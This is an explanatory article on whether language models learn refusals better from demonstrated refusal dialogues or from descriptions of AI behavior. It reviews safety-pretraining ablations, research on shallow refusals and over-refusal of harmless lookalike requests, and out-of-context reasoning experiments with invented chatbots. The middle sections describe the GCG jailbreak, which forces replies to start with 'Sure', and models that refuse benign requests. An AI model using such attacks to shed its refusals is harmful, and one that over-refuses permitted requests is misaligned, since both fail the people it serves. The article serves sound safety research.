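# Demonstrated refusals and described AI behavior in pretraining text

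## What is the difference between showing a refusal and describing one?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Companies build AI assistants on top of such models and train most of them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon or for a message meant to steal passwords. They usually do this by training the model on example conversations in which an assistant refuses. Researchers have also tried adding stories, articles and reports about well-behaved AI systems to the text from which the model first learns language.

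The example conversations are *demonstrations*, in which the assistant replies to a request and the model learns to produce that reply. The stories and articles are *descriptions*, which report how an AI system behaves but are not its reply. A reader could learn from either that an assistant won't write a phishing email. The two differ more for a language model, because of what it learns from a sentence and where in the text it learns it.

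### How a model learns from text

Training begins with pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the task as predicting what comes next after the opening part of a document, which may be a book, a news article, a piece of code or a conversation on a web forum. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of $T$ tokens, the model's error, or loss, is

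$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at place $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the next word in the text is "Sorry" and the model gave it a probability of 1 in 100. That word adds 4.6 to the loss. Had the model given it 1 in 2, it would have added 0.7. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the sum falls, and the words that did come next become more probable *after the text that preceded them*. Most of the difference between showing and describing comes from that last condition.

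Pretraining is the longest of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publishes the full sequence for one family of models, including the data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a third stage used 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do that, in this case through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example replies), then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

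The boundaries between these stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and uses the word for any intermediate phase with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. The format of the text doesn't mark the boundary either, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into midtraining. A refusal transcript can therefore reach a model long before post-training. Descriptions can also come after pretraining. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train on documents that discuss a developer's specification of intended behavior before they do what they call the standard approach, fine-tuning on demonstrations.

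A base model can serve as a crude assistant if it is given the start of a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant" and left to write the Assistant's next part. Marks and colleagues describe the model as predicting the words of a character, much as it would for a character in a novel. They call such a character a persona, and they think post-training refines the Assistant persona while the model continues to predict what that character would say. On this view, the model refuses when it predicts that the Assistant would refuse.

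Supervised fine-tuning uses nearly the same loss. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) goes as far as to call it no different from pretraining. That holds for a single token, but developers commonly add a mask, which *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) writes out alongside the pretraining loss. In slightly simpler notation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

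with $m_t = 1$ for the assistant's tokens and $m_t = 0$ for everything else. The model still reads the user's request, and the request still shapes its prediction of the reply. It just gets no training in writing requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason: loss on the user's words wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorize prompts.

The mask also reduces the number of tokens a model learns from, so comparing documents with question-and-answer pairs of similar content varies the amount of training as well as the format. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study of compassion toward animals, made this kind of comparison. Only the answers in the pairs counted toward the loss, and they averaged 74 tokens. The model trained on pairs therefore learned from about 0.19 million relevant tokens, while the model trained on documents learned from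 5.12 million, about 27 times as many.

### One refusal, written three ways

For example, a user might want a phishing email that appears to come from a bank and tricks people into giving up their passwords.

In the transcript version, a marker opens the user's turn, followed by the request, "Write an email from Northfield Bank that gets customers to type in their password." Another marker opens the assistant's turn, followed by the reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that. The email would trick people into handing over their accounts."

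The same event as a short third-person story:

> Dell had the customer list open when he asked Corva, the office AI, for an email that looked like it came from Northfield Bank. Corva would not write it, because it had seen the list and guessed that Dell wanted to steal the customers' passwords.

And as a declarative document, which is a description in the form of assertion:

> AI systems refuse to write phishing messages. When a user asks for an email that imitates a bank to collect passwords, the system declines, because such emails are used to rob the people who receive them.

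Training on the transcript raises $p(\text{"Sorry"} \mid \text{request, start of the assistant's turn})$ and the probability of each later word of the reply given the words before it. When a real user sends the request to a deployed assistant, the text before the reply is the same or nearly the same, and the model samples its reply from the probabilities that training changed. If the transcript is in pretraining data with no mask, the loss also covers Dell's messages, so the model gets a little better at writing requests for phishing emails. Fine-tuning with the user's turns masked avoids this.

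Training on the story raises $p(\text{"would not write it"} \mid \text{Dell's asking, "Corva"})$, the probability of a narrator's words given the narrator's earlier words. A model that has learned them well is better at continuing stories of this sort. Training on the declarative document raises $p(\text{"refuse"} \mid \text{"AI systems"})$ and $p(\text{"declines"} \mid \text{"When a user asks for … the system"})$, the probabilities of statements about AI systems given earlier statements. Neither text contains an assistant's turn that begins with "Sorry".

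An experimental design by Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, makes the gap easy to see. Their demonstrations are user questions in chat format with a completion for the model to imitate, which begins with "Sorry" if it is a refusal and with "Sure" if it is advice. Their descriptions have an empty prompt and a statement as the completion. The quantity that they measure is

$$\log \frac{p(\text{"Sure"} \mid x)}{p(\text{"Sorry"} \mid x)},$$

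where $x$ is a user's question. Training on a demonstration acts on these probabilities directly. For a description, no term of the loss contains them.

They can move all the same, since every probability comes out of the same parameters. With plain gradient descent and a small step size $\eta$, one training step on a piece of text $d$ changes the log-probability of a refusal $r$ after a request $x$ by about

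$$\Delta \log p_\theta(r \mid x) \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d).$$

If $d$ is the same refusal after the same request, the two gradients are identical, so their product is a square and the refusal can only become more probable. If $d$ is a sentence about AI systems, the sign and size of the product depend on how the model stores information. The product is positive if the parameters that make "AI systems refuse" likely also make "Sorry" likely at the start of a reply, and close to zero if the model has stored the sentence as an isolated fact.

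A model trained on a description of a behavior must still turn it into that behavior, and the training loss doesn't guarantee that it will. Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning, meaning that the model acts on information from its training that is absent from the prompt. In *Taken out of context* (2023), for instance, the model must answer in German after training on a statement that a chatbot does so. Marks and colleagues offer a reason to expect descriptions to have some effect on behavior. If the model treats the Assistant as a character, then statements about the Assistant are evidence about that character, just as examples of its speech are.

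### What changes between the versions

The three phishing texts differ in at least five ways, and the difference between first and third person is only part of one of them.

| Version | Who speaks | Request and refusal side by side? | Reasons | AI named? | Fact or fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The assistant, to the user | Yes, both word for word | One, for the user to read | No, only a role label | Neither |
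| Story | A narrator | Yes, both in paraphrase | One, the character's private guess | Yes, Corva | Fiction |
| Declarative document | An unnamed author | Only as a general rule | One, about phishing in general | No, "AI systems" as a class | Fact |

A writer could change almost any cell without changing the others, but researchers who build training data usually change several features at once.

In a demonstrated refusal, the AI speaks for itself, which was once very rare in pretraining text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports counts of the phrase "as an AI language model": none in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a public pretraining collection, and 0.28 per billion tokens in Dolma, a later one. Two sets of post-training data had 2,664 and 4,907 per billion. The counts understate how often an AI speaks in more recent web text, because the phrase is a stock formula and the Pile dates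 from 2020, before such assistants were widely used. They still show that the habit of speaking as an AI has come mainly from post-training data.

But writing in the first person isn't enough to demonstrate a refusal. Corva could narrate the story herself, and the text would still contain no reply to Dell. A demonstrated refusal also need not come from an AI. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) turned harmful web pages into refusal dialogues for pretraining, then replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. The refusal in such a dialogue is still in the first person and comes straight after the request.

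Maini and colleagues also had a model rewrite the dialogues as educational articles. They told the model to write in the third person, use headings and the tone of an educational website, and focus on the ethical principle instead of the exchange between the two speakers. They did not require the article to mention an AI. The rewriting therefore changed the speaker, separated the refusal from its request, and could remove the AI entirely. If a model trained on the dialogues behaved differently from one trained on the articles, grammatical person would be one of several possible causes.

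Reasons turn up on both sides of the divide. The refusals in *Safety Pretraining* had to include a short explanation of why the request was harmful. On the side of description, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had language models write about an AI that faces a choice, with an account of why it acted as it did and why it would not have taken the other option. In one sample a code-reviewing system called the Monitor reports a security flaw, although the report will trigger an audit of its own work, and the text goes through its weighing of the risks at length. (This is good conduct but not a refusal of a harmful request. Most of what Tice and colleagues cover is deception, power-seeking and the like, and results on those topics may not carry over to phishing.)

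One advantage of stories is that a narrator can set out a character's reasons and inner state along with the action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fiction for this reason in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of alignment training at the AI company Anthropic. An ordinary transcript includes only the reasons that the assistant gives to the user. Corva's guess about the passwords would appear in a transcript only if she chose to accuse Dell of theft.

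The documents also differ in what they call the AI. Tice and colleagues mostly write "the AI" or use a title like the Monitor, whereas many of the documents in *Teaching Claude Why* are about Claude, the assistant that the training is meant to shape. Whether a model can act on descriptions at all is a separate question from whether a sentence about Corva should affect what Claude does.

Tice and colleagues mixed fact and fiction in a single body of text, which included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and lecture transcripts alongside science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Kutasov and colleagues ran some tests on clearly fictional stories alone and others on documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcasts. A chat transcript is neither fact nor fiction in this sense, because it shows an exchange without an author saying that it is true.

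### Texts that do both

Real training data are rarely as easy to classify as the phishing example. If the story quoted Dell's request and Corva's answer directly, the words "Sorry, I can't help with that" would follow the request itself, introduced by "Corva said" instead of a marker for the assistant's turn. That difference is much smaller than the one between a refusal and a general statement about AI systems. Kutasov and colleagues' instructions for revising documents required the viewpoint of a third party discussing Claude's behavior, but made an exception for direct quotations and example conversations. A corpus made this way can contain demonstrations within its descriptions, so its results can't be attributed to description alone.

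Layout can also make a description look like a demonstration. One sample in *Alignment Pretraining* is a lecture transcript with a speaker label, but it is entirely description. The lecturer talks about an AI that turned down a foreign government's offer of computing power.

Transcripts can consist mostly of explanation. Kutasov and colleagues print a conversation in which the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks how large an automated defensive action can be before it needs human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a number, saying that the decision belongs with the operations teams, the company's leadership and perhaps regulators. It then spends several paragraphs on an earlier outage, tiered responses, faster approval procedures and demand during heat waves. The refusal makes up only a few of the tokens that train the model. The rest is general reasoning about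 when automation needs oversight, and much of it could appear in a declarative document with few changes.

The hardest case to classify comes from the same work. To compare formats, Kutasov and colleagues converted each of their documents about Claude into a chat. They had Claude write a user question that the document would answer, and used a lightly rephrased version of the document as the reply. In a phishing example, the user would ask how the assistant handles requests for fake bank emails, and the assistant would answer that it declines them. This is a demonstration by the definition above, in the first person and in chat format. But it makes the model more likely to answer a question about refusing with a statement about refusing. When Dell asks for the email, the model still has to generalize from describing a refusal to actually refusing.

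## What does a model learn from refusal dialogues in pretraining?

Refusal dialogues in pretraining text teach a model to continue a harmful request with a refusal before post-training teaches it to act as an assistant. Maini and colleagues found that this early training has an effect beyond that of post-training. After later training on mathematics had weakened the models' refusals, those that had seen the dialogues complied with fewer harmful requests than those that had not. Compliance was lowest when the pretraining text also included articles about why harmful acts are wrong, but the experiment can't show whether articles work better than dialogues.

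### From harmful web pages to refusals

The dialogues began as ordinary web pages. Maini and colleagues scored the harmfulness of each page from 0 to 5. Mild profanity gets a 1, extremist views or slurs a 4, and violent threats or instructions for crimes a 5. Two classifiers scored every page, and the researchers used the higher score. This rule catches more of the harmful pages but also flags many harmless ones.

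A language model rewrote the pages scored 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, parent-child conversations and similar formats, with an explanation next to each sensitive idea. It turned the pages scored 4 or 5 into the refusal dialogues, a dataset called RefuseWeb. A web page may not contain a request, so the model often had to invent one from the page's harmful content. Its instructions listed categories to draw on, such as harassment, malware, fraud, disinformation and privacy.

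The assistant's reply had to follow five rules: acknowledge the request without judging the person, say clearly that it could not fulfil the request, briefly explain what was wrong with it, suggest a constructive alternative where one made sense, and stay respectful throughout. For the fake email from Northfield Bank, such a reply might be: "I see that you want to reach the bank's customers. I can't write a message that collects their passwords, because people could lose their savings. I could help you write a warning about emails like that."

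Maini and colleagues replaced the speaker labels with names and occupations for variety and realism, which affects what a model can learn from the dialogues. Training on a dialogue in which a student asks a teacher for malware and the teacher refuses makes refusals more probable after harmful requests in general. Nothing in such a dialogue links refusing to AI systems, so the model will learn to refuse as an assistant only if the behavior generalizes to the assistant's turn by itself or post-training makes the connection. The researchers report no run with the original labels, so the effect of the change is unknown.

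Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, then rewrote the dialogues as the third-person articles that make up the Moral Education dataset. The article made from the phishing dialogue might explain that fake bank messages exploit people's trust and can cost them their savings. It would not need to mention a request, a refusal or an AI system, so most such articles would not count as descriptions of AI behavior.

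### What the ablation measured

Maini and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a method one at a time, to find out which data mattered. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different mixes of text and gave them all the same post-training, which included several sets of example refusals. Every model then refused almost all harmful requests, which made the mixes hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, before measuring the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Harmless training of this kind is known to weaken refusals, so the test measures how well they last.

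| Pretraining text | ASR after the mathematics training | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rephrased pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus Moral Education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Removing harmful text made the models less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on such text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

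The fall from 33.6% to 25.1% is the best evidence here for demonstrated refusals. All the models were also trained on refusals in post-training, so the 8.5-point drop is the additional effect of the dialogues in pretraining. But the dialogues also introduced topics from the worst pages, those with scores of 4 and 5, which the training text otherwise left out. The result for filtered data suggests that exposure to these topics may help by itself. A run with those pages rephrased, and no refusals, would have separated the two effects.

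In the published version, Maini and colleagues report a headline drop from 38.8% to 8.4%. The final figure is lower than any in the table, but it includes the effect of one more measure. They scattered a warning marker through the unsafe pages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the marker. Refusal dialogues and articles did not cause this part of the drop.

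Maini and colleagues did use the marker to test when a model should get a safety signal. ASR after the mathematics training was about 8% with the marker in pretraining, compared with about 30% with ordinary pretraining and the marker only in instruction tuning. They did not run the same comparison for the dialogues, which would have meant moving RefuseWeb from pretraining to fine-tuning. Their ablation compares refusals at both stages with refusals at the later stage only, so it doesn't show whether more refusals in post-training would have worked as well.

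The extra data did little harm to general ability. The model trained on raw data averaged 42.8% over nine standard benchmarks, and the one trained on the full mix averaged 42.9%, although the GSM8K score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%.

### Articles on top of dialogues

Adding the dialogues lowered ASR by 8.5 points, and adding the moral education articles lowered it by 5.1. The dialogues also removed a larger share of the remaining successful attacks, about a quarter compared with about a fifth for the articles. Maini and colleagues nevertheless write that moral education "brings the largest gain". The last row, which adds the articles, does have the lowest ASR, but each row keeps the earlier additions, so any new addition that helps will produce a new low.

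The ablation doesn't show that the dialogues work better than the articles, because the articles were added last. Suppose that each dataset would cut ASR by 8 points if added alone, and that 3 of those points come from requests that both datasets fix. Whichever dataset is added first would then get credit for 8 points and the other for 5, entirely because of the order. Three optional datasets allow eight combinations. The ablation covers four of them, and none of the four includes the articles without the dialogues.

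The amount of text may also have differed. Maini and colleagues report more than 100 billion tokens of rephrased pages, but they give no token counts for RefuseWeb or Moral Education and don't say whether they matched the two. Their project page lists the training recipes and configurations as still to come. The articles were also rewrites of the dialogues, so adding them exposed the model to the same harmful topics a second time, and this repetition could account for some of the 5.1 points.

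Even a fair comparison of these two datasets would not show whether telling a model that AI systems refuse is helpful, because the articles teach why an act is harmful. If the articles had worked better, that would have been evidence for the value of moral explanation. A document stating that AI systems decline to write phishing emails might have a much smaller effect, or a larger one.

Another problem with the measure is that the judge deciding whether an attack had succeeded was instructed not to count vague, harmless or merely analytical text as compliance. A model that answers a request for a phishing email with three paragraphs on the dangers of phishing is therefore counted as resisting the attack, although it has not refused. Training on educational articles about harmful topics could plausibly produce this kind of answer. That may be good enough for safety, but it makes a lower ASR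 weak evidence that the articles taught the model to refuse, and even weaker evidence for Maini and colleagues' suggestion that the model "begins to internalize principles".

### Starting later in pretraining

If refusals in pretraining help, a developer has to decide how early to add them. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, with the same datasets and model size and several of the same researchers. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each. Three trained only on safe text until the researchers added the safety data, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. The fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

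With ordinary sampling, the base models that started getting safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the model that never got it was the least safe. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. For the models that also went through the mathematics training, Sam and colleagues give the best start as about 20% in their results, 0% or 20% in a caption, and 20% to 60% in the abstract, so 20% fits all three. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best, probably because the model needs long training to connect the warning marker with harmful text.

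We can't tell from this when refusal dialogues in particular should start, because they were always introduced together with the rephrased pages, and in one version of the experiment with the markers too. The best time to introduce the mixture could be right for the rephrased pages but poor for the dialogues.

Timing also changed how much safety data the model saw. A model that starts at 0% sees the safety data mixed into all 600 billion tokens, one that starts at 20% into 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% into 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because safety did not rise steadily with the amount. That result counts against the idea that more is always better, but a middle amount could be best, which would give the same pattern even if timing made no difference. To separate the effects of timing and amount, a study would have to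 hold the number of safety tokens fixed and change only their position. Each of these runs took 32 H100 processors six to seven days, which helps explain why neither study tried more combinations.

Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to tell safe from harmful text. The earlier the safety data began, the better the classifier did, though the improvement was slight without the markers. Yet with ordinary sampling, the models that had safety data from the start (0%) were not the safest. A model can evidently represent the difference between harmful and harmless text more clearly without refusing more often. As a hypothesis for later work, they suggest that very early safety data leads to shallow rules of thumb, while a model that already has a stable grasp of language can absorb the lesson more deeply.

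### The opening phrase and the reason

Worry about shallow refusals goes back to 2024, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Sam and colleagues cite the finding as a reason for moving safety into pretraining. The probability of a refusal after a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$p(\text{refusal} \mid x) = p(\text{opening} \mid x)\; p(\text{rest} \mid x, \text{opening}).$$

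Even a base model nearly always continues a reply that begins "Sorry, I can't" as a refusal, because it was trained on text in which such sentences end that way. Training can therefore produce reliable refusals just by making this opening more likely. But anything that makes the opening less likely also makes these refusals less likely. If the probability of the opening drops from 95% to 40%, refusals that begin this way can occur at most 40% of the time, however good the explanation after it would have been.

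Some attacks aim at precisely this point. Sam and colleagues used a method called GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the reply likely to start with "Sure" when an attacker appends it to a harmful request. With ordinary sampling, the time at which the safety data entered pretraining made no noticeable difference to the success of these attacks. Earlier practice at refusing did not, on this test, make the opening any harder to dislodge. (With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% did resist much better.)

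A demonstrated refusal usually contains an opening phrase and a reason, and RefuseWeb's rules required both. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the replies to the harmful requests were built. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look similar, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" The model trained on full refusals refused to answer that question.

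These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with two test sets in each column:

| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason, then refusal phrase | 60% and 54% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |
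| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% and 46% | 2% and 4% |

One model was trained on replies that only give a reason for refusing and never contain the words "I can't". When asked how to blow up a house, it replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous and could kill people, and it gave no instructions. It did explain how to inflate a balloon when asked.

In the last row, the fixed opening "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage as the refusal phrase, even though it isn't a refusal. So the trouble seems to come largely from starting every reply to a risky-looking request with the same words, whatever they are. When Kim and Kim replaced the single refusal phrase with 15 different ones, the model answered 55% of the lookalikes in both sets, better than with one phrase but worse than with none.

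Kim and Kim tested which words the models were reacting to by blanking out one word of a prompt at a time and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply changed. They used 79 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. For the model trained on full refusals, the word that mattered most was a risky one such as "kill" in 48 prompts and a word central to the meaning in only 7. For the model trained on reasons alone, it was a word central to the meaning in 78. The opening phrase of a refusal appears to teach the model to respond to alarming words with a stock reply.

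Another of their tests is less convincing than they suggest. They added the refusal phrase only to training replies about one keyword, such as "money" or "shoot", and report that the model became more cautious about that keyword while staying about the same on the others. This is roughly right for most keywords. But the share of harmless money questions that the model answered fell from 60% to 42% in all four models trained with refusals about a different keyword. It fell only slightly further, to 36%, in the model trained with refusals about money, a difference of three questions out of 50.

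Dropping the refusal phrase may also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Mistral-7B complied with 1% and 0% of them after training on full refusals, 4% and 6% after training on reasons alone, and 6% and 8% when the reasons named the act. Kim and Kim call safety comparable, and when they used GPT-5.1 as the judge, the gap between full refusals and reasons alone was never more than 3 points. Training on the refusal phrase alone gave the worst results against attacks that disguise the request. Averaged over four benchmarks of such attacks, Mistral complied 27% of the time after training on the phrase alone, 15% after training on the reason alone, and 16% after training on both.

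This suggests another explanation for the gain from Moral Education. The articles differed from the dialogues in format, but they also had far more reasoning and no refusal phrase. Kim and Kim got useful effects from reasons given within dialogues, and Kutasov and colleagues' long answer about the power grid also gave its reasons within a reply. RefuseWeb with longer and more specific explanations might have produced some of the same gain as the articles. This is only a possibility, because Kim and Kim fine-tuned on a few hundred refusals instead of pretraining on a large corpus, and they tested for false refusals and disguised attacks, not for whether the effects survive later training on mathematics.

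### Refusing harmless requests

Kim and Kim's evidence suggests that training on RefuseWeb could cause some over-refusal. All of its dialogues followed one set of instructions, every reply had to acknowledge the request and state that the speaker couldn't help, and some of the source pages were probably harmless. Maini and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether over-refusal occurred. In their introduction, they write that they "observe modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" and refer the reader to their results. In the results, they write that safety pretraining doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness or increase over-refusal. The caption to those results describes the safety-pretrained model as more helpful on harmless requests that sound harmful.

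All three statements concern one test, in which the models answered 300 harmless requests on controversial or harmful-sounding topics and GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as helpful, unhelpful, partly refusing or fully refusing. SafeBeam may explain the disagreement. Sam and colleagues later found that, with ordinary sampling, models that got the safety data early (at 0% or 20%) complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, these models refused slightly more often because the search sometimes reached the warning marker and stopped. Both statements could be true if Maini and colleagues were referring to SafeBeam in their introduction and ordinary sampling in their results, but they don't make that distinction.

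The later test was also easier because its requests came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, few of which resemble the balloon question. Neither study reports over-refusal for a model trained on the dialogues without the articles, so the other data could be offsetting any false refusals that RefuseWeb causes.

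## When does a described behavior become something the model does?

Training a model on a description of a behavior can lead it to behave that way, but not reliably. In experiments since 2023, this happened more often when the training text described the behavior in many different wordings, when the prompt named the AI described in the text, and when the model was large.

### Acting on what is not in the prompt

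In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" only for conclusions that a model reaches through non-trivial reasoning without writing any of it out. In one of his examples, the model is told to answer immediately who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To reply "Camilo José Cela", it has to combine her birth year, 1989, with what it knows about the prize, without writing down either step.

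*Taken out of context* ties the definition more closely to training data. Suppose the connection between a prompt $x$ and a training document $d$ is obvious only to a reader who understands both. The model reasons out of context if $d$ influences its reply to $x$, which requires that the model would have replied differently without $d$.

A model can give the same reply for different reasons. Suppose a user asks "What's the weather like?" and the model answers "Es ist sonnig." It may be following an instruction in the prompt to answer in German, or repeating a memorized example from training text that contained this exact question and answer. It is reasoning out of context if the training text contained only a statement that an AI called Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt doesn't mention a language. We can't tell these cases apart from the reply alone, so researchers have to control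 both the training text and the prompt. Even then, as Evans admits, it is often uncertain whether a model has memorized an answer. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by using invented chatbots, because no earlier text can describe them.

### Seven invented chatbots

*Taken out of context* fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven such chatbots, with no examples of their responses. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo picks out the name in a message, Narwhal labels a message's sentiment, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Each of the 100 test questions per chatbot named the chatbot in the prompt, gave it an input, and checked whether the model continued as that chatbot would. The overall score is the average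 over the seven chatbots.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. It scored at most 6%, up from 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task. Five passes through the data gave a worse result than one.

They then had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions until there were 300 versions for each chatbot, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none showed the behavior. Accuracy rose to 17%. In related runs that kept the dataset size fixed, replacing a tenth of the repeated sentences with paraphrases was enough to beat the untrained model.

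It is still unclear why varied wording matters so much. A plausible reason is that a model can predict 300 copies of a sentence perfectly by memorizing one sequence of words, whereas 300 different wordings have little in common except the fact they state. Word order may also matter. The researchers noticed that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not become more likely to give his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Training on a sentence helps the model predict its end from its beginning much more than its beginning from its end. A set of paraphrases will include some that put the facts in the order the test needs.

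The researchers also added training text about three other chatbots, with descriptions and 50 demonstrations for each. In one demonstration, a chatbot called Oryx writes that it is Oryx and so must respond in French, then answers "Bien". The researchers hoped the model would learn from these cases that descriptions predict replies, and apply this to Pangolin and the rest. The demonstrations raised the largest model's accuracy from 17% to 37% when the training text included paraphrases, but did not help without them.

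These are the results with both paraphrases and demonstrations. The last column averages the individual chatbots' scores, which for GPT-3 are reported only to the nearest ten percent.

| Model | All seven chatbots | Quokka's fixed phrase | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 10% | 60% | 2% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 14% | 80% | 2% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 29% | 90% | 18% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion) | 37% | 100% | 25% |
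| LLaMA-7B | 22% | 76% | 13% |
| LLaMA-13B | 23% | 98% | 11% |

Accuracy rose with model size in both families, but much of the score came from Quokka. Its description contains the exact words of its reply, so the model only has to repeat them. Without Quokka, the two smallest GPT-3 models got almost nothing right, and the larger LLaMA model did no better than the smaller one. GPT-3 accuracy still rose with size, but mainly on opposites and calling codes. Pangolin, the best-known example from this work, scored 0% with every GPT-3 model on this prompt.

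The wording of the test prompt also affected accuracy. Davinci scored 42% when the prompt had the same format as the demonstrations and 19% when it looked like a line of Python code. Adding a worked example from one of the extra chatbots before the question, as a hint that the model should act on what it had learned, lowered accuracy, in one format from 34% to 8%. A behavior that depends this much on phrasing is hard to rely on in a deployed assistant, because users phrase their requests in many different ways.

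All these prompts named the chatbot. In the last of the three experiments, the prompts referred to the chatbot indirectly, for example as "Latent's AI assistant". Some documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, others that Pangolin answers in German, and no document said both. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. Most results were close to zero, except on the German task with one prompt format, where GPT-3 models usually answered in German. The researchers argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this exception. The experiment still suggests that every extra fact a model has to supply for itself makes the behavior much less likely.

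### Knowing the description without following it

A model might fail to speak German as Pangolin because it never learned the description. The researchers tested for this by asking about the chatbots' tasks in 50 prompts that were not in the training data and checking the answers for keywords. Given enough data, even the smallest model recalled the descriptions about as well as the largest, but it acted on them only 10% of the time, nearly always by repeating Quokka's phrase.

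Lack of skill is another possible explanation. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code can't behave like Aardvark, however well it remembers what Aardvark does. A test of this put the task description directly in the prompt, after a few examples of instructions being followed. Every model did better this way than from training alone, and the gap was wider for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. So the large model could do more of the tasks than it did, and it could state what each chatbot was supposed to do, but it often failed to use that description when responding as the chatbot.

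Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, write the two abilities as separate losses. In slightly simpler notation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decl}} = -\log p_\theta(s \mid c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x).$$

Here $s$ is the text of an instruction and $c$ is a context that points to it, such as a name. Given an input $x$, the instruction would produce the output $y$. For Pangolin, $c$ is the name, $s$ is "answers in German", $x$ is the question about the weather and $y$ is "Es ist sonnig". Training on descriptions lowers the loss on the left. The recall test measures roughly that loss, so models pass it easily, but the user's experience depends on the loss on the right.

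### Newer models

Models from 2024 and 2025 get further, usually because researchers changed the training as well as the model. Cook and colleagues mainly used open Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Their instructions were short, randomly generated Python functions, so the models could not have been trained on them before. Training on a function's code taught the models little or nothing about what the function would return for a given number.

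The result changed when the models first learned how instructions relate to behavior. They trained on the code of 100 functions with 30 worked examples for each, then on the code of 100 new functions with no examples. The 14-billion-parameter model then got the new functions right 37% of the time. In terms of the gradient formula given earlier, the first stage brings a training step on the description closer in direction to a training step on the behavior. Cook and colleagues offer essentially the same explanation.

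They report that one instruction can then replace up to 100 examples, not counting the 3,000 examples of other functions used in the first stage. Learning an instruction in training was still less reliable than having it in the prompt. As in the older findings, larger models did better, and the method needed varied wording in the text around each instruction.

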